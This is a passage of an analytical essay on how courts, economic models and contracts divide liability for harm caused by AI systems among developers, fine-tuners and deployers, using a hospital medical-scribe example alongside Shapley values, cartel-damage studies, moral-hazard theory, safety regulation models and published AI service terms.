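Courts usually begin with the but-for test, under which a defendant's fault counts as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. The test fails when harm is overdetermined, meaning that there were more faults than were needed to cause it. The standard example is two careless campers whose fires merge and burn down a lodge that either fire alone would have destroyed. Neither camper's fault passes the test, because the lodge would have burned down anyway.

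Something similar could happen with the scribe. Suppose the fine-tuner's alarm for dangerous doses doesn't work, and the hospital has switched all alarms off. Patients suffer $12m of harm from overdoses that a working alarm would have stopped. Neither company could have prevented this harm alone, because the alarm needed to be both repaired and switched on. The avoidable harm is therefore zero for each company, so the but-for test would excuse both.

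The Shapley value assigns each company $6m, because whichever fault comes first in an order adds the whole $12m and the other adds nothing. However, no judgment is acceptable here, because each company would have to pay at least the $12m it would have caused alone, and together they would pay twice the loss.

Legal scholars have tried to repair the but-for test with the NESS test, under which a fault is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. Both alarm faults pass, since each was enough by itself. But the test doesn't measure how much each cause contributed. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, illustrate this with three firms that poison a fish pond. The chemical becomes lethal above 75 units. One firm releases 50 units and the other two release 30 each, so the large polluter and either small one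 would together have been enough. Only the large polluter is a cause under the but-for test, while all three are causes under the NESS test. Under the Shapley value, the large polluter bears two-thirds of the loss and the others one-sixth each.

This approach builds on work by the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, who argued in 2009 that causation comes in degrees and measured those degrees with power indices. Ferey and Dehez replaced the indices with the Shapley value.

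Two parties can receive the same Shapley share even though they contributed to the harm in different ways. In another example, three people overload a railway bridge. The heaviest load alone would have made the bridge collapse under a train, and so would the other two loads together. The formula again assigns two-thirds to the person with the heaviest load and one-sixth to each of the others. But that load was sufficient for the collapse and not necessary, while the large polluter's fault was necessary for the harm and not sufficient. Some courts might want to treat those two parties differently.

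American courts have treated overdetermined harm inconsistently, according to *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (Lando and Schweizer, 2021). In one case, two bullets hit a man wearing a defective bulletproof vest, and either wound would have killed him. His family won against the vest's maker on appeal, although a sound vest would have stopped only one bullet. In another, a company leased out a car with bad brakes, and the driver hit a pedestrian without trying to brake. The court did not treat the leasing company as a cause. The broken alarm is similar to the second case, so the fine-tuner might escape liability in practice.

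### Cartel damages

The most detailed numerical test of Shapley shares for liability involves cartels, which are groups of competitors that agree to raise prices. Under the EU's 2014 directive on antitrust damages, cartel members are jointly and severally liable, and contribution claims between them depend on their "relative responsibility for the harm caused". The directive lists turnover, market share and role in the cartel as possible criteria but doesn't specify which to use.

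*Responsibility-based allocation of cartel damages* (Napel and Welter, 2017) models three firms, two of which sell close substitutes. A cartel of all three raises the price of firm 1's product by 37.5, from 44.7 to 82.2. A cartel of only firms 1 and 2 would raise it by 28.2, firms 1 and 3 by 1.7, and firms 2 and 3 by 0.7. The table shows how different rules would divide the damages owed to one of firm 1's customers.

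| Rule | Firm 1 (%) | Firm 2 (%) | Firm 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 46.0 | 44.7 | 9.3 |
| Equal shares | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Units sold by the cartel | 14.8 | 38.3 | 47.0 |
| Cartel revenue | 18.9 | 46.0 | 35.1 |
| Cartel profit | 16.3 | 46.2 | 37.6 |
| Revenue under competition | 29.7 | 39.1 | 31.2 |

Firm 3 sells the most units during the cartel, so a rule based on units sold charges it five times its Shapley share, although the firm barely affects the price this customer pays. Profit is no better a guide because, as Napel and Welter point out, a firm outside the cartel may gain the most from the higher prices without having caused them. The same objection applies to charging an AI developer 90 per cent of the damages because it earns 90 per cent of the revenue.

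In *Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages*, Napel and Welter (2021) tested whether the errors of a market-share rule would cancel out over many customers, which might make the rule workable. They assumed that every customer of a four-firm cartel received compensation, and varied the firms' sizes, their costs and how closely they competed. No rule based on sales, revenue or profit stayed close to the Shapley shares in every setting. Profit shares came closest in one setting but did badly in most of the others.

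The 2017 paper also offers a shortcut that classifies the harm each group would have caused as either big or small. In the three-firm example, 28.2 and 37.5 clearly count as big, and 1.7 and 0.7 as small. The shortcut gives shares of 50, 50 and 0 per cent, which are closer to the Shapley shares than those from any rule in the table.

The shortcut is much less reliable for the $12m harm, where the possible amounts are $2m, $4m, $6m and $12m. If only $12m counts as big, each company pays $4m. If $6m also counts, the developer and the fine-tuner pay $6m each and the hospital pays nothing, even though it would have caused $2m of harm alone. If $4m counts as well, the developer pays $8m and the others pay $2m each. The companies would therefore argue about which amounts count as big.

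### Estimating harm that didn't happen

All of these calculations require estimates of what would have happened without particular faults. Napel and Welter quote a practitioner who considers the data for a full cartel model "exceedingly difficult or downright impossible to obtain" in almost all real cases. They reply that courts need counterfactual estimates anyway, because an overcharge is the difference between the actual price and a hypothetical one. That is fair, but estimating one hypothetical is easier than estimating the many that a Shapley calculation requires.

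Courts attempt such estimates when they have to. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric* (1932), a boy lost his balance on a bridge, grabbed a power company's exposed wires as he fell, and was electrocuted. The New Hampshire court limited the company's liability to the value of his prospects at that moment, since the fall would probably have killed or badly injured him. For asbestos, where no one can reconstruct an individual case, Ferey and Dehez suggest using epidemiological models to estimate the expected harm from each group of exposures.

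AI accidents are easier to investigate than asbestos cases in one respect, because investigators can run the software again. Researchers already replace one layer at a time in the laboratory, as Domingues and colleagues did with models and training data. After an accident, an investigator could similarly replay the recording of a consultation through the scribe with one company's fault corrected.

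Suppose the scribe writes a wrong dose in 60 of 1,000 replays as the hospital used it, and in 20 of 1,000 with proper safeguards. This would show that the weakened safeguards tripled the error rate for that recording, but not whether they caused the original error. If the weakened version would also have failed in all the situations that produced the 20 failures, a third of the 60 errors would have happened anyway, and the chance that the fine-tuner's fault was necessary is two-thirds. If the two sets of failures don't overlap, the fault was necessary every time. Replays can't show how much the two sets overlap, because no one can observe the same run with and without the fault. Reusing the same random numbers doesn't solve this, since a different model may turn them into different words.

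Replays are more useful for harm spread over many cases. If the same rates applied to 100,000 notes, the safeguards would have reduced the expected number of errors from 6,000 to 2,000, whichever possibility was true. A court could therefore divide the total harm to a large group of patients with more confidence than the harm to any one of them.

The choice of replacement also matters. Lando and Schweizer distinguish between what would have happened if a wrongdoer had taken care and what would have happened if it had not acted at all. In one of their examples, a cricket ground has a nine-foot wall, but reasonable care required ten feet. If a ball clears the wall at twelve feet and hits someone, a ten-foot wall would not have prevented the injury, but not playing cricket would have. Replaying a consultation with the developer's original model tests the second case, because it removes the fine-tuner's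 work altogether. To test the first, an investigator would have to repeat the fine-tuning with reasonable care, and do so several times, because Fraser and colleagues found that the effect of fine-tuning on safety varies with the random seed.

Correcting the developer's fault is harder still. The investigator would need a version of the base model without the flaw, which may not exist, and would have to repeat the fine-tuning on it. A later model might lack the flaw but would differ in many other ways.

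No one can replay the hospital's missing review. Other clinicians could read the same notes to see how many errors they catch, but they would probably read more carefully in a test than on a busy ward. With an AI agent, anyone replaying an incident would also have to guess how other people and systems would have responded if the agent had acted differently.

Investigators also need access to the exact model that caused the harm. OpenAI's policy is to switch off a fine-tuned model when it retires the base model, which could make a replay impossible unless the company keeps a copy. This evidence therefore depends on companies storing models, settings and logs before anyone knows they will be needed.

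Lando and Schweizer note that when the evidence is too poor to separate the wrongdoers' contributions, courts may hold each of them liable for all the harm they jointly caused. The companies would then be back to dividing the whole loss by percentages of fault.

### Causal contribution and blame

A Shapley share measures how much a fault contributed to the harm, not how bad the fault was. A hospital where one tired clinician skipped the review would have the same share as one whose managers abolished reviews to save money, if the same injuries followed. Napel and Welter use the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of responsibility, which has three parts: the person was at fault, the act caused the harm, and the faulty aspect of the act was relevant to how it caused the harm. The formula helps only with causation, so a court has to decide who was at fault before applying it.

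That decision can change everyone's share. Suppose the court finds that no developer could have discovered the latent flaw at the time, so the developer was not negligent. The court then takes the flaw as given and divides liability between the fine-tuner and the hospital. With the flaw present, the fine-tuner's fault alone would have caused $6m of harm, the hospital's alone $4m, and both together $12m. Although neither company did anything different, the fine-tuner's share rises from $3.67m to $7m and the hospital's from $3.67m to $5m.

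Under negligence law, the patients would bear part of the loss unless the other two companies were charged for the effects of a flaw they didn't create. That charge may seem unfair, but care by those two companies would have prevented the loss entirely. Under strict liability, the developer would still owe its $4.67m, because care would be no defence.

The formula can account for misconduct through its weights, but the theory doesn't determine what they should be. Napel and Welter would give a cartel's ringleader a weight above 1. They concede that their model can't determine how far above, but suggest that regulators' fines might serve as a reference point. They would also give a member that exposed the cartel a weight of zero for harm to other members' customers, since EU law normally excuses it from compensating those customers. An AI statute could do something similar for a company that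 promptly reported an incident.

Giving every party equal weight is also a judgement. Ferey and Dehez quote the economist H. Peyton Young's warning that treating parties symmetrically is implausible if they differ in some other way that should affect the division. For AI companies, such differences might include how much each knew and whether it had ignored earlier warnings.

### What Lando and Schweizer prove about care

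Lando and Schweizer ask whether Shapley shares would lead wrongdoers to take proper care in the first place. In their main example, two firms can pollute a river. Pollution from both kills 100 fish, and pollution from only one kills 70. Each fish is worth one unit of money, and each firm can prevent its own pollution for 49 units. The cheapest outcome is for both firms to prevent their pollution, which costs 98 units and saves 100.

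Under the but-for test, a firm that pollutes alongside the other owes only 30, the difference between 100 and 70. Each firm would rather pay 30 than 49 if it expects the other to pollute, so both may pollute. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that it is also stable for both to take care, because a lone polluter would owe 70. Lando and Schweizer added that it can be stable for both to pollute.

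The Shapley value removes the bad outcome. If both firms pollute, each owes the average of 70 and 30, which is 50. That is slightly more than the cost of prevention, so each firm is better off taking care, whatever the other does.

The general theorem concerns negligence, where a party that takes due care pays nothing. It assumes that courts set the standard of care at the level that minimises the total cost of precautions and harm. If damages follow the Shapley value, everyone meeting that standard is a stable outcome, and any other stable outcome has the same total cost. The proof works because the negligent parties together pay at least the full harm their negligence caused.

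Many other rules meet that condition, including equal shares among the negligent parties, the NESS test, and division by the amount each firm polluted. The theorem therefore supports making negligent companies cover the whole loss, but it does not favour the Shapley value over other ways of splitting it. The but-for test gives more than enough incentive in the $12m example, where the avoidable amounts add up to $24m. A different rule is needed in the case of the broken alarm, where those amounts add up to zero.

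Lando and Schweizer prefer the Shapley value to the NESS test for other reasons, including how it handles faults that counteract each other. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug that would kill a patient, but a nurse forgets to give it, and the patient suffers a minor setback from going untreated. The NESS test makes the nurse liable for the setback. The Shapley value also counts the life that the nurse's mistake saved, so the doctor bears all the liability.

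The theorem has limits that matter for AI. It doesn't account for insolvency or for how much of an activity companies should undertake, and its model of harm fits regular pollution better than rare accidents. It also assumes that the parties choose their precautions without knowing each other's choices. But in an AI value chain, the developer usually chooses first, and the fine-tuner can test the finished model before choosing its own precautions.

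## How the division changes investment in safety

A company decides how much to spend on safety by comparing the cost with the losses it expects to avoid, so the rule for dividing damages also affects how much harm occurs. Suppose the developer, the fine-tuner and the hospital always pay 30, 50 and 20 per cent of the damages. The hospital bears the whole cost of its own precautions but saves only a fifth of the damages they prevent. It would turn down a $1m precaution that prevented $3m of harm, because its share of the damages would fall by only $0.6m.

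### Holmström's theorem

To see how large this effect can be, suppose each of the three companies can prevent $h million of expected harm a year at a cost of $h²/4 million. Ideally, each would keep spending until preventing another dollar of harm cost a dollar, at h = 2. Together they would spend $3 million a year and prevent $6 million of harm.

A company that pays a share s of the damages gains s × h − h²/4 from preventing harm h, and this gain is greatest at h = 2s. With shares of 30, 50 and 20 per cent, the companies prevent $0.6m, $1m and $0.4m of harm, or $2m in total. The total would be the same if they paid equal shares or if one company paid all the damages, so the shares in this example affect only how much of the harm each company prevents. Adding a fourth company with the same costs would raise the ideal total to $8m but leave the actual total at $2m.

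A more ingenious way of sharing would not help. The economist Bengt Holmström proved this in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) for people who share what they produce together, and damages work the same way with the signs reversed. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a full proof, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose some sharing rule led every member of a team to make the ideal effort.
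2. If one member slacked slightly and output fell by $1, that member would save about $1 of effort, because at the ideal level the last bit of effort costs as much as it produces.
3. To deter this, the rule must cut the slacker's pay by at least that $1.
4. Nobody can see who slacked, so the rule must cut every member's pay by $1. In a team of three, total pay must fall by $3.
5. But the members share exactly what they produce, so total pay falls by only $1, which is a contradiction.

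The proof holds only if the members must share out exactly what they produce. In Border's example, each member gets a fixed sum if the team reaches its target and nothing if it falls short. For damages, the equivalent is to collect more from the companies than the victims lost. *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998) describes a rule of this kind by Miceli and Segerson, under which each company pays for all the harm it adds to what the others cause. In the $12m case with three faults, the developer would pay $10m, the fine-tuner $8m and the hospital $6m. The patients would receive $12m and the other $12m would have to go elsewhere, perhaps to a public fund. The companies and the patients would then have a strong reason to settle privately and keep the $12m that would have gone to the fund.

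Holmström also assumed that the members don't mind risk. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found that if members dislike risk, a contract that punishes all but one of them after a bad result can sometimes produce the ideal effort without any money leaving the team. A court could hardly adopt such a rule, because it would have to excuse one company for reasons unrelated to its conduct.

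### Why a negligence standard can work

Holmström's theorem applies when nobody can observe each member's effort. But a court deciding negligence examines each company's conduct, and a company that took enough care owes nothing. *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* (Landes and Posner, 1980) was an early economic analysis of liability with several wrongdoers. *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1989) compared the efficiency of the rules courts use to divide damages.

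Suppose the law requires each company in the example to spend the ideal $1m, which prevents $2m of harm. If the other two comply and the hospital spends nothing, the hospital saves $1m but owes $2m for the harm it should have prevented, so it is better off complying. If all three spend nothing, they save $3m and owe $6m between them. However the court divides the $6m, at least one company pays more than it saved and would have done better to comply. The only stable outcome is therefore for all three to comply.

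This depends on joint and several liability. If the hospital were the only careless company and owed 20 per cent of the $2m, it would pay $0.4m and still be $0.6m better off than if it had taken care. The court would attribute the other $1.6m to companies that had taken care, so the patients could not collect it. This would not meet Lando and Schweizer's condition for proper care, which is that careless companies together pay at least the full harm their carelessness caused.

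Strict liability brings back the original problem, because careful companies have to pay their shares too. Kornhauser and Revesz show this with two firms that dump waste at the same landfill and pay in proportion to what they dump. When one firm dumps more, the other's bill also rises, so each firm ignores part of the damage it does. As long as both firms can pay, the result is the same whether liability is joint or several.

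Negligence law works only if courts can identify the right standard of care and determine what each company did. If the standard is too low, companies will meet it and stop there.

### The amount of use

Even a careful company's product causes some harm, and more use usually means more harm. *Sharing Residual Liability* gives the example that someone who drives 10,000 miles a year is about ten times as likely to have an accident as someone who drives 1,000. Economists call the amount of use the "activity level".

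*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares how the two main liability rules affect how much people do a risky activity. Under negligence law, a careful driver pays nothing for accidents and so has no legal reason to drive less. Under strict liability, the driver pays for every accident and so will drive only when a trip is worth more than its expected harm.

Suppose that using the scribe for another 100,000 notes a year would save the hospital $0.3m of clinicians' time but cause $0.5m of harm that no reasonable precaution could prevent. Under negligence law, the hospital would go ahead and patients would bear the $0.5m. It would also go ahead if it were strictly liable for 20 per cent of the harm, because it would pay only $0.1m. It would hold back only if it had to pay at least 60 per cent.

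If the developer alone were strictly liable, it could pass the cost on by adding $5 to its charge for each note, and the extra notes would then not be worth the price to the hospital. A higher flat annual fee would not have this effect, because the hospital would pay the same amount however many notes it produced. How the contract sets the price can therefore matter as much as which company is liable.

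### Companies that cannot pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed what happens when a company's assets are smaller than the harm it might cause. Suppose a fine-tuner with $1m in assets has a 10 per cent chance of causing $10m of harm, and could halve that chance for $0.3m. The precaution is worth taking because it would prevent an expected $0.5m of harm. But under strict liability, it would save the fine-tuner only 5 per cent of $1m, or $50,000. Negligence law gives a slightly stronger incentive, because a careful fine-tuner would escape liability altogether, but that is worth only $100,000, still far less than the $0.3m cost.

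A company that can't pay may also make its partners less careful, which Kornhauser and Revesz call a "domino" effect. Suppose a flaw will eventually expose patients' records and cause $10m of harm, half of it attributable to a fine-tuner with no assets. The developer could spend $0.5m to reduce the total harm to $8m.

Suppose a precaution would reduce the harm from $10m to $8m. Under joint and several liability, a developer with $7m would go bankrupt either way, so it has no reason to spend anything on the precaution. Under several liability it would owe $4m instead of $5m, and the $1m saving would justify the precaution. A developer with $50m would save the full $2m under joint and several liability, so it would be willing to spend up to that much, compared with $1m under several liability. Joint and several liability is therefore better for safety when the developer is rich, but several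 liability can be better when the developer can pay its own share but not everyone else's.

The largest AI developers are mostly in the rich group for ordinary injuries, but they might not be for a catastrophe. Small developers of open-weight models could be in the middle group even for fairly modest harms.

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* lists four factors in choosing between liability and safety regulation: whether companies would be unable to pay for the harm they cause, how much they know about their risks compared with the regulator, the chance that nobody will sue them, and administrative costs. For AI, the first two conflict. Many fine-tuners could not pay for a serious accident, which favours regulation, but developers know far more about their models than regulators do, which favours liability.

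### A safety rule that makes a product less safe

Regulation has its own incentive problem in a chain of companies. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a game between a developer and a "domain specialist", which is a fine-tuner in the terms used here. It has four steps:

1. A regulator sets a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer's model, the final product or both.
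2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer brings the model to safety level β₀.
4. The fine-tuner raises it to the final level β₁, and the companies share the revenue.

Either company can also walk away, in which case neither earns anything. In the simplest version, safety is the only thing customers pay for. If r is the revenue per unit of final safety, δ is the developer's share and c₀ and c₁ are cost coefficients, then

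developer's profit = δ × r × β₁ − c₀ × β₀²

fine-tuner's profit = (1 − δ) × r × β₁ − c₁ × (β₁ − β₀)².

If the two companies share revenue equally, revenue is 4 per unit of safety, and both cost coefficients are 1, each company earns 2 from another unit of safety. A company that has added x units faces a marginal cost of 2x per unit, so each company adds 1 unit and final safety is 2.

| Floors | Developer adds | Fine-tuner adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Fine-tuner's profit |
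|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.8 on the fine-tuner | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.60 | 0.36 |
| 2.2 on the fine-tuner | 0.10 | 2.10 | 2.2 | 4.39 | 0 |
| 1 on the developer, 2.2 on the fine-tuner | 1 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.40 | 2.96 |
| 1.1 on the developer, 2.2 on the fine-tuner | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.19 | 3.19 |
| 2 on the developer, 4 on the fine-tuner | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In this example, every floor between 1.5 and 2 on the fine-tuner alone makes the product less safe. With a floor of 1.8, which is lower than the product's existing level of safety, the developer knows that final safety will be at least 1.8 even if it does nothing. It can stop investing and earn 3.6, half the revenue, instead of the 3 it earned before. The fine-tuner then has to do all the safety work, and it accepts because a profit of 0.36 is better than none.

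A higher floor of 2.2 on the fine-tuner improves safety, but the developer does just enough to stop the fine-tuner from withdrawing and takes all the profit. Floors of 1 on the developer and 2.2 on the fine-tuner reach the same level of safety while keeping the developer's contribution where it was, though the fine-tuner's profit falls slightly, from 3 to 2.96. Raising the developer's floor to 1.1 makes both companies better off than they were without rules.

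Both companies can gain from regulatory floors because of the problem Holmström identified. Each company receives only half of what its work earns, so each does half of what would be best for the pair. Floors of 2 and 4 would raise their work to the best level. They could promise each other to do more, but the fine-tuner moves last and would profit by breaking its promise. Laufer and colleagues therefore describe regulation as a commitment device, and suggest that this could explain why some companies ask to be regulated.

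Laufer and colleagues prove that the backfiring isn't limited to these numbers. Whenever both companies get part of the revenue in this version of the game, some weak floor on the fine-tuner alone lowers safety. A larger share for the developer widens the range of harmful floors. They also simulate a game in which customers pay for performance as well as safety and one developer supplies three fine-tuners. In one example, a downstream floor made two of the three products less safe and reduced total safety.

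The AI Act places duties on both upstream and downstream companies, but final safety can still fall if the upstream duties are weak. With minimum safety levels of 0.5 for the developer and 1.8 for the fine-tuner, the developer would cut its contribution from 1 to 0.5 and final safety would fall to 1.8.

### Fees negotiated after the developer has invested

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a more reassuring result about downstream rules. The paper considers one developer, which it calls the provider, that sells access to its model to several competing firms. Accidents cost the firms money through damaged reputations or fines, and safety training makes accidents less frequent. The developer first invests in safety, and each firm negotiates an access fee with it. The firms then do their own safety training and compete for customers.

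Each firm using the model has a target level of safety and does whatever training is needed to reach it from the level the developer provides. A minimum safety requirement has no effect if it is below that target. If it is higher, the firms do more and the developer never does less. But a very strict requirement could be so expensive to meet that the firms stop using the model.

Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' results to their game's quadratic costs and its lack of competition and explicit bargaining over fees. How the developer is paid seems to matter most. In Laufer and colleagues' game, a developer that does nothing keeps its agreed share of the revenue. In Tsoy's, it negotiates a lower fee because the firms will have to spend more to fix its model.

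Changing the payment in the worked example stops the floor from backfiring, even with the same quadratic costs and only one fine-tuner. Suppose that, after the developer has invested, the two companies negotiate a lump-sum fee that splits the remaining gain equally. The fine-tuner then keeps all the revenue from any safety it adds, so it adds 2. The developer still adds 1, and final safety is 3. A floor of 2.9 on the fine-tuner would change nothing, and a floor of 3.2 would lead the developer to add slightly more, about 1.07.

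The developer still invests half the ideal amount in this version because it gets half of the gain. Tsoy finds the same weakness with many firms. When the firms pay a flat subscription and still do some safety training of their own, the developer collects

n = (m × φ × ρ × λ ÷ λₚ)^(1 ÷ (1 − ρ))

units of safety data. Here m is the number of firms, φ is the developer's bargaining power between 0 and 1, ρ measures how well its data carries over to the firms' tasks, and λ and λₚ are the costs of a unit of data to a firm and to the developer. The amount that would maximise the whole industry's profit has the same formula without φ.

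With ten firms, equal data costs, and φ and ρ both equal to ½, the developer collects 6.25 units of data when 25 would be best. The products are no less safe, because each firm makes up the lost safety with its own data. But the firms duplicate work, because each firm's data helps only itself, while the developer's helps all ten. The developer collects 18.75 fewer units and the firms together collect 25 more, so the industry wastes 6.25 units.

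The firms may instead spend too much on safety. Tsoy finds that competition leads them to spend more than would maximise the industry's profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. Customers may well benefit from the extra spending.

### Passing liability on through fees

In Tsoy's basic model, the firms that use the AI bear all the costs of accidents. In an extension, the developer is also liable, and fees are charged per unit of use. Suppose the firms expect to pay $2m a year for accidents, and a new law makes the developer pay $1.2m of that. The developer raises its fees by a total of $1.2m a year, so nobody's profit or investment in safety changes.

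If this is right, much of the argument over whether developers or deployers should be liable is only about who pays. Adding liability, instead of moving it from one company to another, has a different effect. It gives the companies more reason to prevent accidents but also makes the product less profitable, which reduces what they are willing to invest. Safety improves if further training can prevent most of the accidents that the new liability covers.

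A developer can pass its liability costs on in full through its fee only under conditions that many AI value chains don't meet. The developer and each firm have to bargain over the firm's safety work and the fee together, so the developer must be able to check that the firm does the work. A developer that gives its weights away has no fee to raise. A bankrupt fine-tuner doesn't pay its share of the damages whatever its contract says, so moving its liability to a solvent developer has an effect that the contract can't cancel.

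Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic harm. The analysis covers errors such as toxic output or unqualified advice, which become steadily rarer with more training data. It does not support leaving liability for a catastrophe with small deployers on the grounds that the cost would be shared through fees anyway. Small deployers could not pay such a bill, so they would have little reason to demand a safer AI model or pay more for one.

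### Liability for hallucinations

A hallucination is a plausible but false answer from a language model. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) examines whether the developer or the deployer should pay when a hallucination causes harm.

In the paper's model, an expert such as a doctor chooses between a safe option and a risky one that might hurt someone else. Before choosing, the expert can buy a recommendation from an AI system. The recommendation is correct unless the system hallucinates, in which case it is correct only half the time. The expert can pay to check the output, which exposes some hallucinations but not all. The developer can spend money to make the system more reliable, but the expert can't see whether the developer has done so.

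If the expert using the AI is liable, the expert checks its recommendations whenever checking is worthwhile and takes only risks worth taking. But the developer invests nothing in improving the AI, because it can't charge more for improvements its customers can't see. If the developer is liable, it does invest, but the expert makes worse decisions. An expert who isn't worried about reputation will follow every favourable recommendation without checking it. One who is worried may check too much, or avoid using AI where it would help.

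De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making the deployer liable can be better only if it leads the deployer to check for hallucinations. The paper's illustrative figures show how the better choice of who is liable can change as the technology improves. In that example, checking exposes 80 per cent of hallucinations, and reputation matters too little to make an expert check when the developer is liable. The gain in the table is the companies' combined profit after compensating victims, in the paper's arbitrary units.

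| Reliability before investment | Who is liable | Reliability after investment | Expert checks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Deployer | 50% | Yes | 1.12 |
| 50% | Developer | 63% | No | 0.99 |
| 80% | Deployer | 80% | Yes | 2.04 |
| 80% | Developer | 89% | No | 2.19 |

The two rules do equally well when the system starts out about 65 per cent reliable. The expert's checks are worth more than the developer's improvements below that level and less above it. The exact figure has no significance for real products, but the reasoning applies to the medical scribe. There is a good case for making the hospital pay when nobody read the note if the scribe makes frequent errors that a clinician could easily catch, but the case weakens as errors become rarer or harder to spot.

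Better checking by experts can also lead a liable developer to invest too little in safety. As experts become better at catching hallucinations, the developer expects to pay for fewer of them.

De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the developer liable only if the expert checked the output. Experts then check too often, partly to escape liability. Once the system is so reliable that experts no longer check it, the developer is never liable and stops investing. A negligence standard that required checks only when they were worthwhile would probably avoid both problems, but a court would have to know when a check was worthwhile. Dividing liability by percentage brings back the earlier trade-off, because a larger share for the expert improves checking but reduces the developer's investment.

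Publishing reliable test results might do more than any of these. If customers could see how reliable a system was, they would pay more for a better one. De Chiara and colleagues show that deployer liability would then produce both the right investment and the right amount of checking. This result holds only if the deployer can pay damages in full, and their model includes only one developer and no separate fine-tuner.

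### What evidence could test these models

The economic models help identify which facts an argument depends on. The argument for regulating only deployers, for example, depends on whether developers would earn less if they supplied a less safe AI model. The economic models can't show how large any of these effects would be in practice, because their costs and revenues are assumptions.

Both models are also too optimistic about fine-tuning. Laufer and colleagues assume that the fine-tuner can't make the product less safe than the AI model it received, and in Tsoy's model a firm's own training can only add to safety. But Fraser and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken an AI model's safety training. If a fine-tuner can accidentally undo the developer's work, extra investment by the developer may achieve less than either model predicts, and retesting after fine-tuning becomes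 more important.

None of the three papers on AI tests its predictions against data. Doing so would require figures for safety spending by both developers and their customers, before and after a change in the rules. Anthropic's one-week estimate of its safety compute is a start, but it covers only one company.

The AI Act may let researchers test these two views, because its downstream duties don't begin until December 2027. If developers cut their safety work when those duties arrive, that would support Laufer and colleagues, while steady or rising investment would fit Tsoy's model better. Researchers would need to start collecting data on safety investment before then, and would have to separate the effect of the new duties from other changes in AI over the same period.

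## Contracts, insurance and who pays in practice

In Tsoy's model, the companies respond to a change in liability by adjusting their fees. Contracts can also move a loss directly by specifying in advance which company will bear it if a court orders someone to pay. The published terms of leading developers mostly move losses downstream.

### The terms developers offer

Contracts for AI services move losses mainly through these terms:

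- An indemnity is a promise to pay for claims that outsiders bring against the other company.
- A liability cap limits how much one company can recover from the other.
- A warranty disclaimer withdraws any promise that the product will work properly.
- A use restriction forbids certain uses, and a customer that ignores it can lose its protection.

Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic supplies its models and their outputs "as is". Each party's liability to the other is capped at "Fees paid by Customer for the Services in the previous 12 months", even in claims for negligence or a defective product. Anthropic indemnifies customers against intellectual property claims but not against claims for injuries. The customer has to judge whether an output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it first.

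The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement has a similar cap, with exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. OpenAI does warrant that its services will match their documentation. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, add that OpenAI doesn't intend its services for diagnosing or treating patients, and that a company using them in health care is responsible for complying with the law. Customers are also responsible for supervising OpenAI's agents and for what the agents do on their behalf.

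Open-weight licences give the user even less protection. The licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page provides the 2026 model "as is" and rules out all liability. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* likewise leaves the risks of use with the licensee. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a Llama licence clause that also makes the licensee indemnify Meta "from and against any claim by any third party" arising from the licensee's use of the model. The Kimi K3 licence has no such clause. If a patient sued Moonshot AI and won, Moonshot could seek a contribution from the company that fine-tuned the model but could not use the licence to demand the whole amount.

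| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI | Moonshot AI (Kimi K3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty for the model's answers | None | None, but the service must match its documentation | None |
| Usual limit on what the developer owes | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | Nothing |
| Outside claims the developer covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | None |
| Outside claims the customer covers | Those related to its inputs or to forbidden uses | Those related to its content, its applications or a breach of the agreement | None |

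Caps like these are common. TermScout, a company that analyses contracts, and Stanford's CodeX centre reported in March 2025 that 88 per cent of AI vendors capped their own liability. Only 33 per cent offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims, so the leading developers are more generous than most in that respect. The largest customers may get better terms than the published ones, though these are not always disclosed. ServiceNow, for example, did not disclose the terms of the three-year deal it signed with OpenAI in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026).

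### Tracing a $10m claim through a cap

Suppose the fine-tuner buys access to the developer's model under a liability cap like Anthropic's, and had paid $0.6m in fees in the year before a patient is injured. The loss is $10m, and a court again assigns 30 per cent of it to the developer, 50 per cent to the fine-tuner and 20 per cent to the hospital. The companies are jointly and severally liable.

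If the patient collects the full $10m from the fine-tuner, the fine-tuner can recover $2m from the hospital but only $0.6m from the developer, so it bears $7.4m instead of $5m. The cap does not reduce what the patient receives, because the patient never agreed to it.

If the patient collects from the developer instead, the cap protects the fine-tuner, because it limits what the developer and fine-tuner owe each other. The developer recovers $2m from the hospital and $0.6m from the fine-tuner, and pays the remaining $7.4m itself.

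An indemnity can change this result, because neither Anthropic's cap nor OpenAI's applies to indemnities. OpenAI's customers agree to cover third-party claims related to their applications, which would include the scribe. Under that clause, the fine-tuner could owe the developer everything except the hospital's $2m. Anthropic's customers cover claims related to their inputs, which might include a consultation recording. They don't have to pay to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's breach of the agreement or violation of the law.

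| Contract between developer and fine-tuner | Patient collects from | Developer pays ($m) | Fine-tuner pays ($m) | Hospital pays ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
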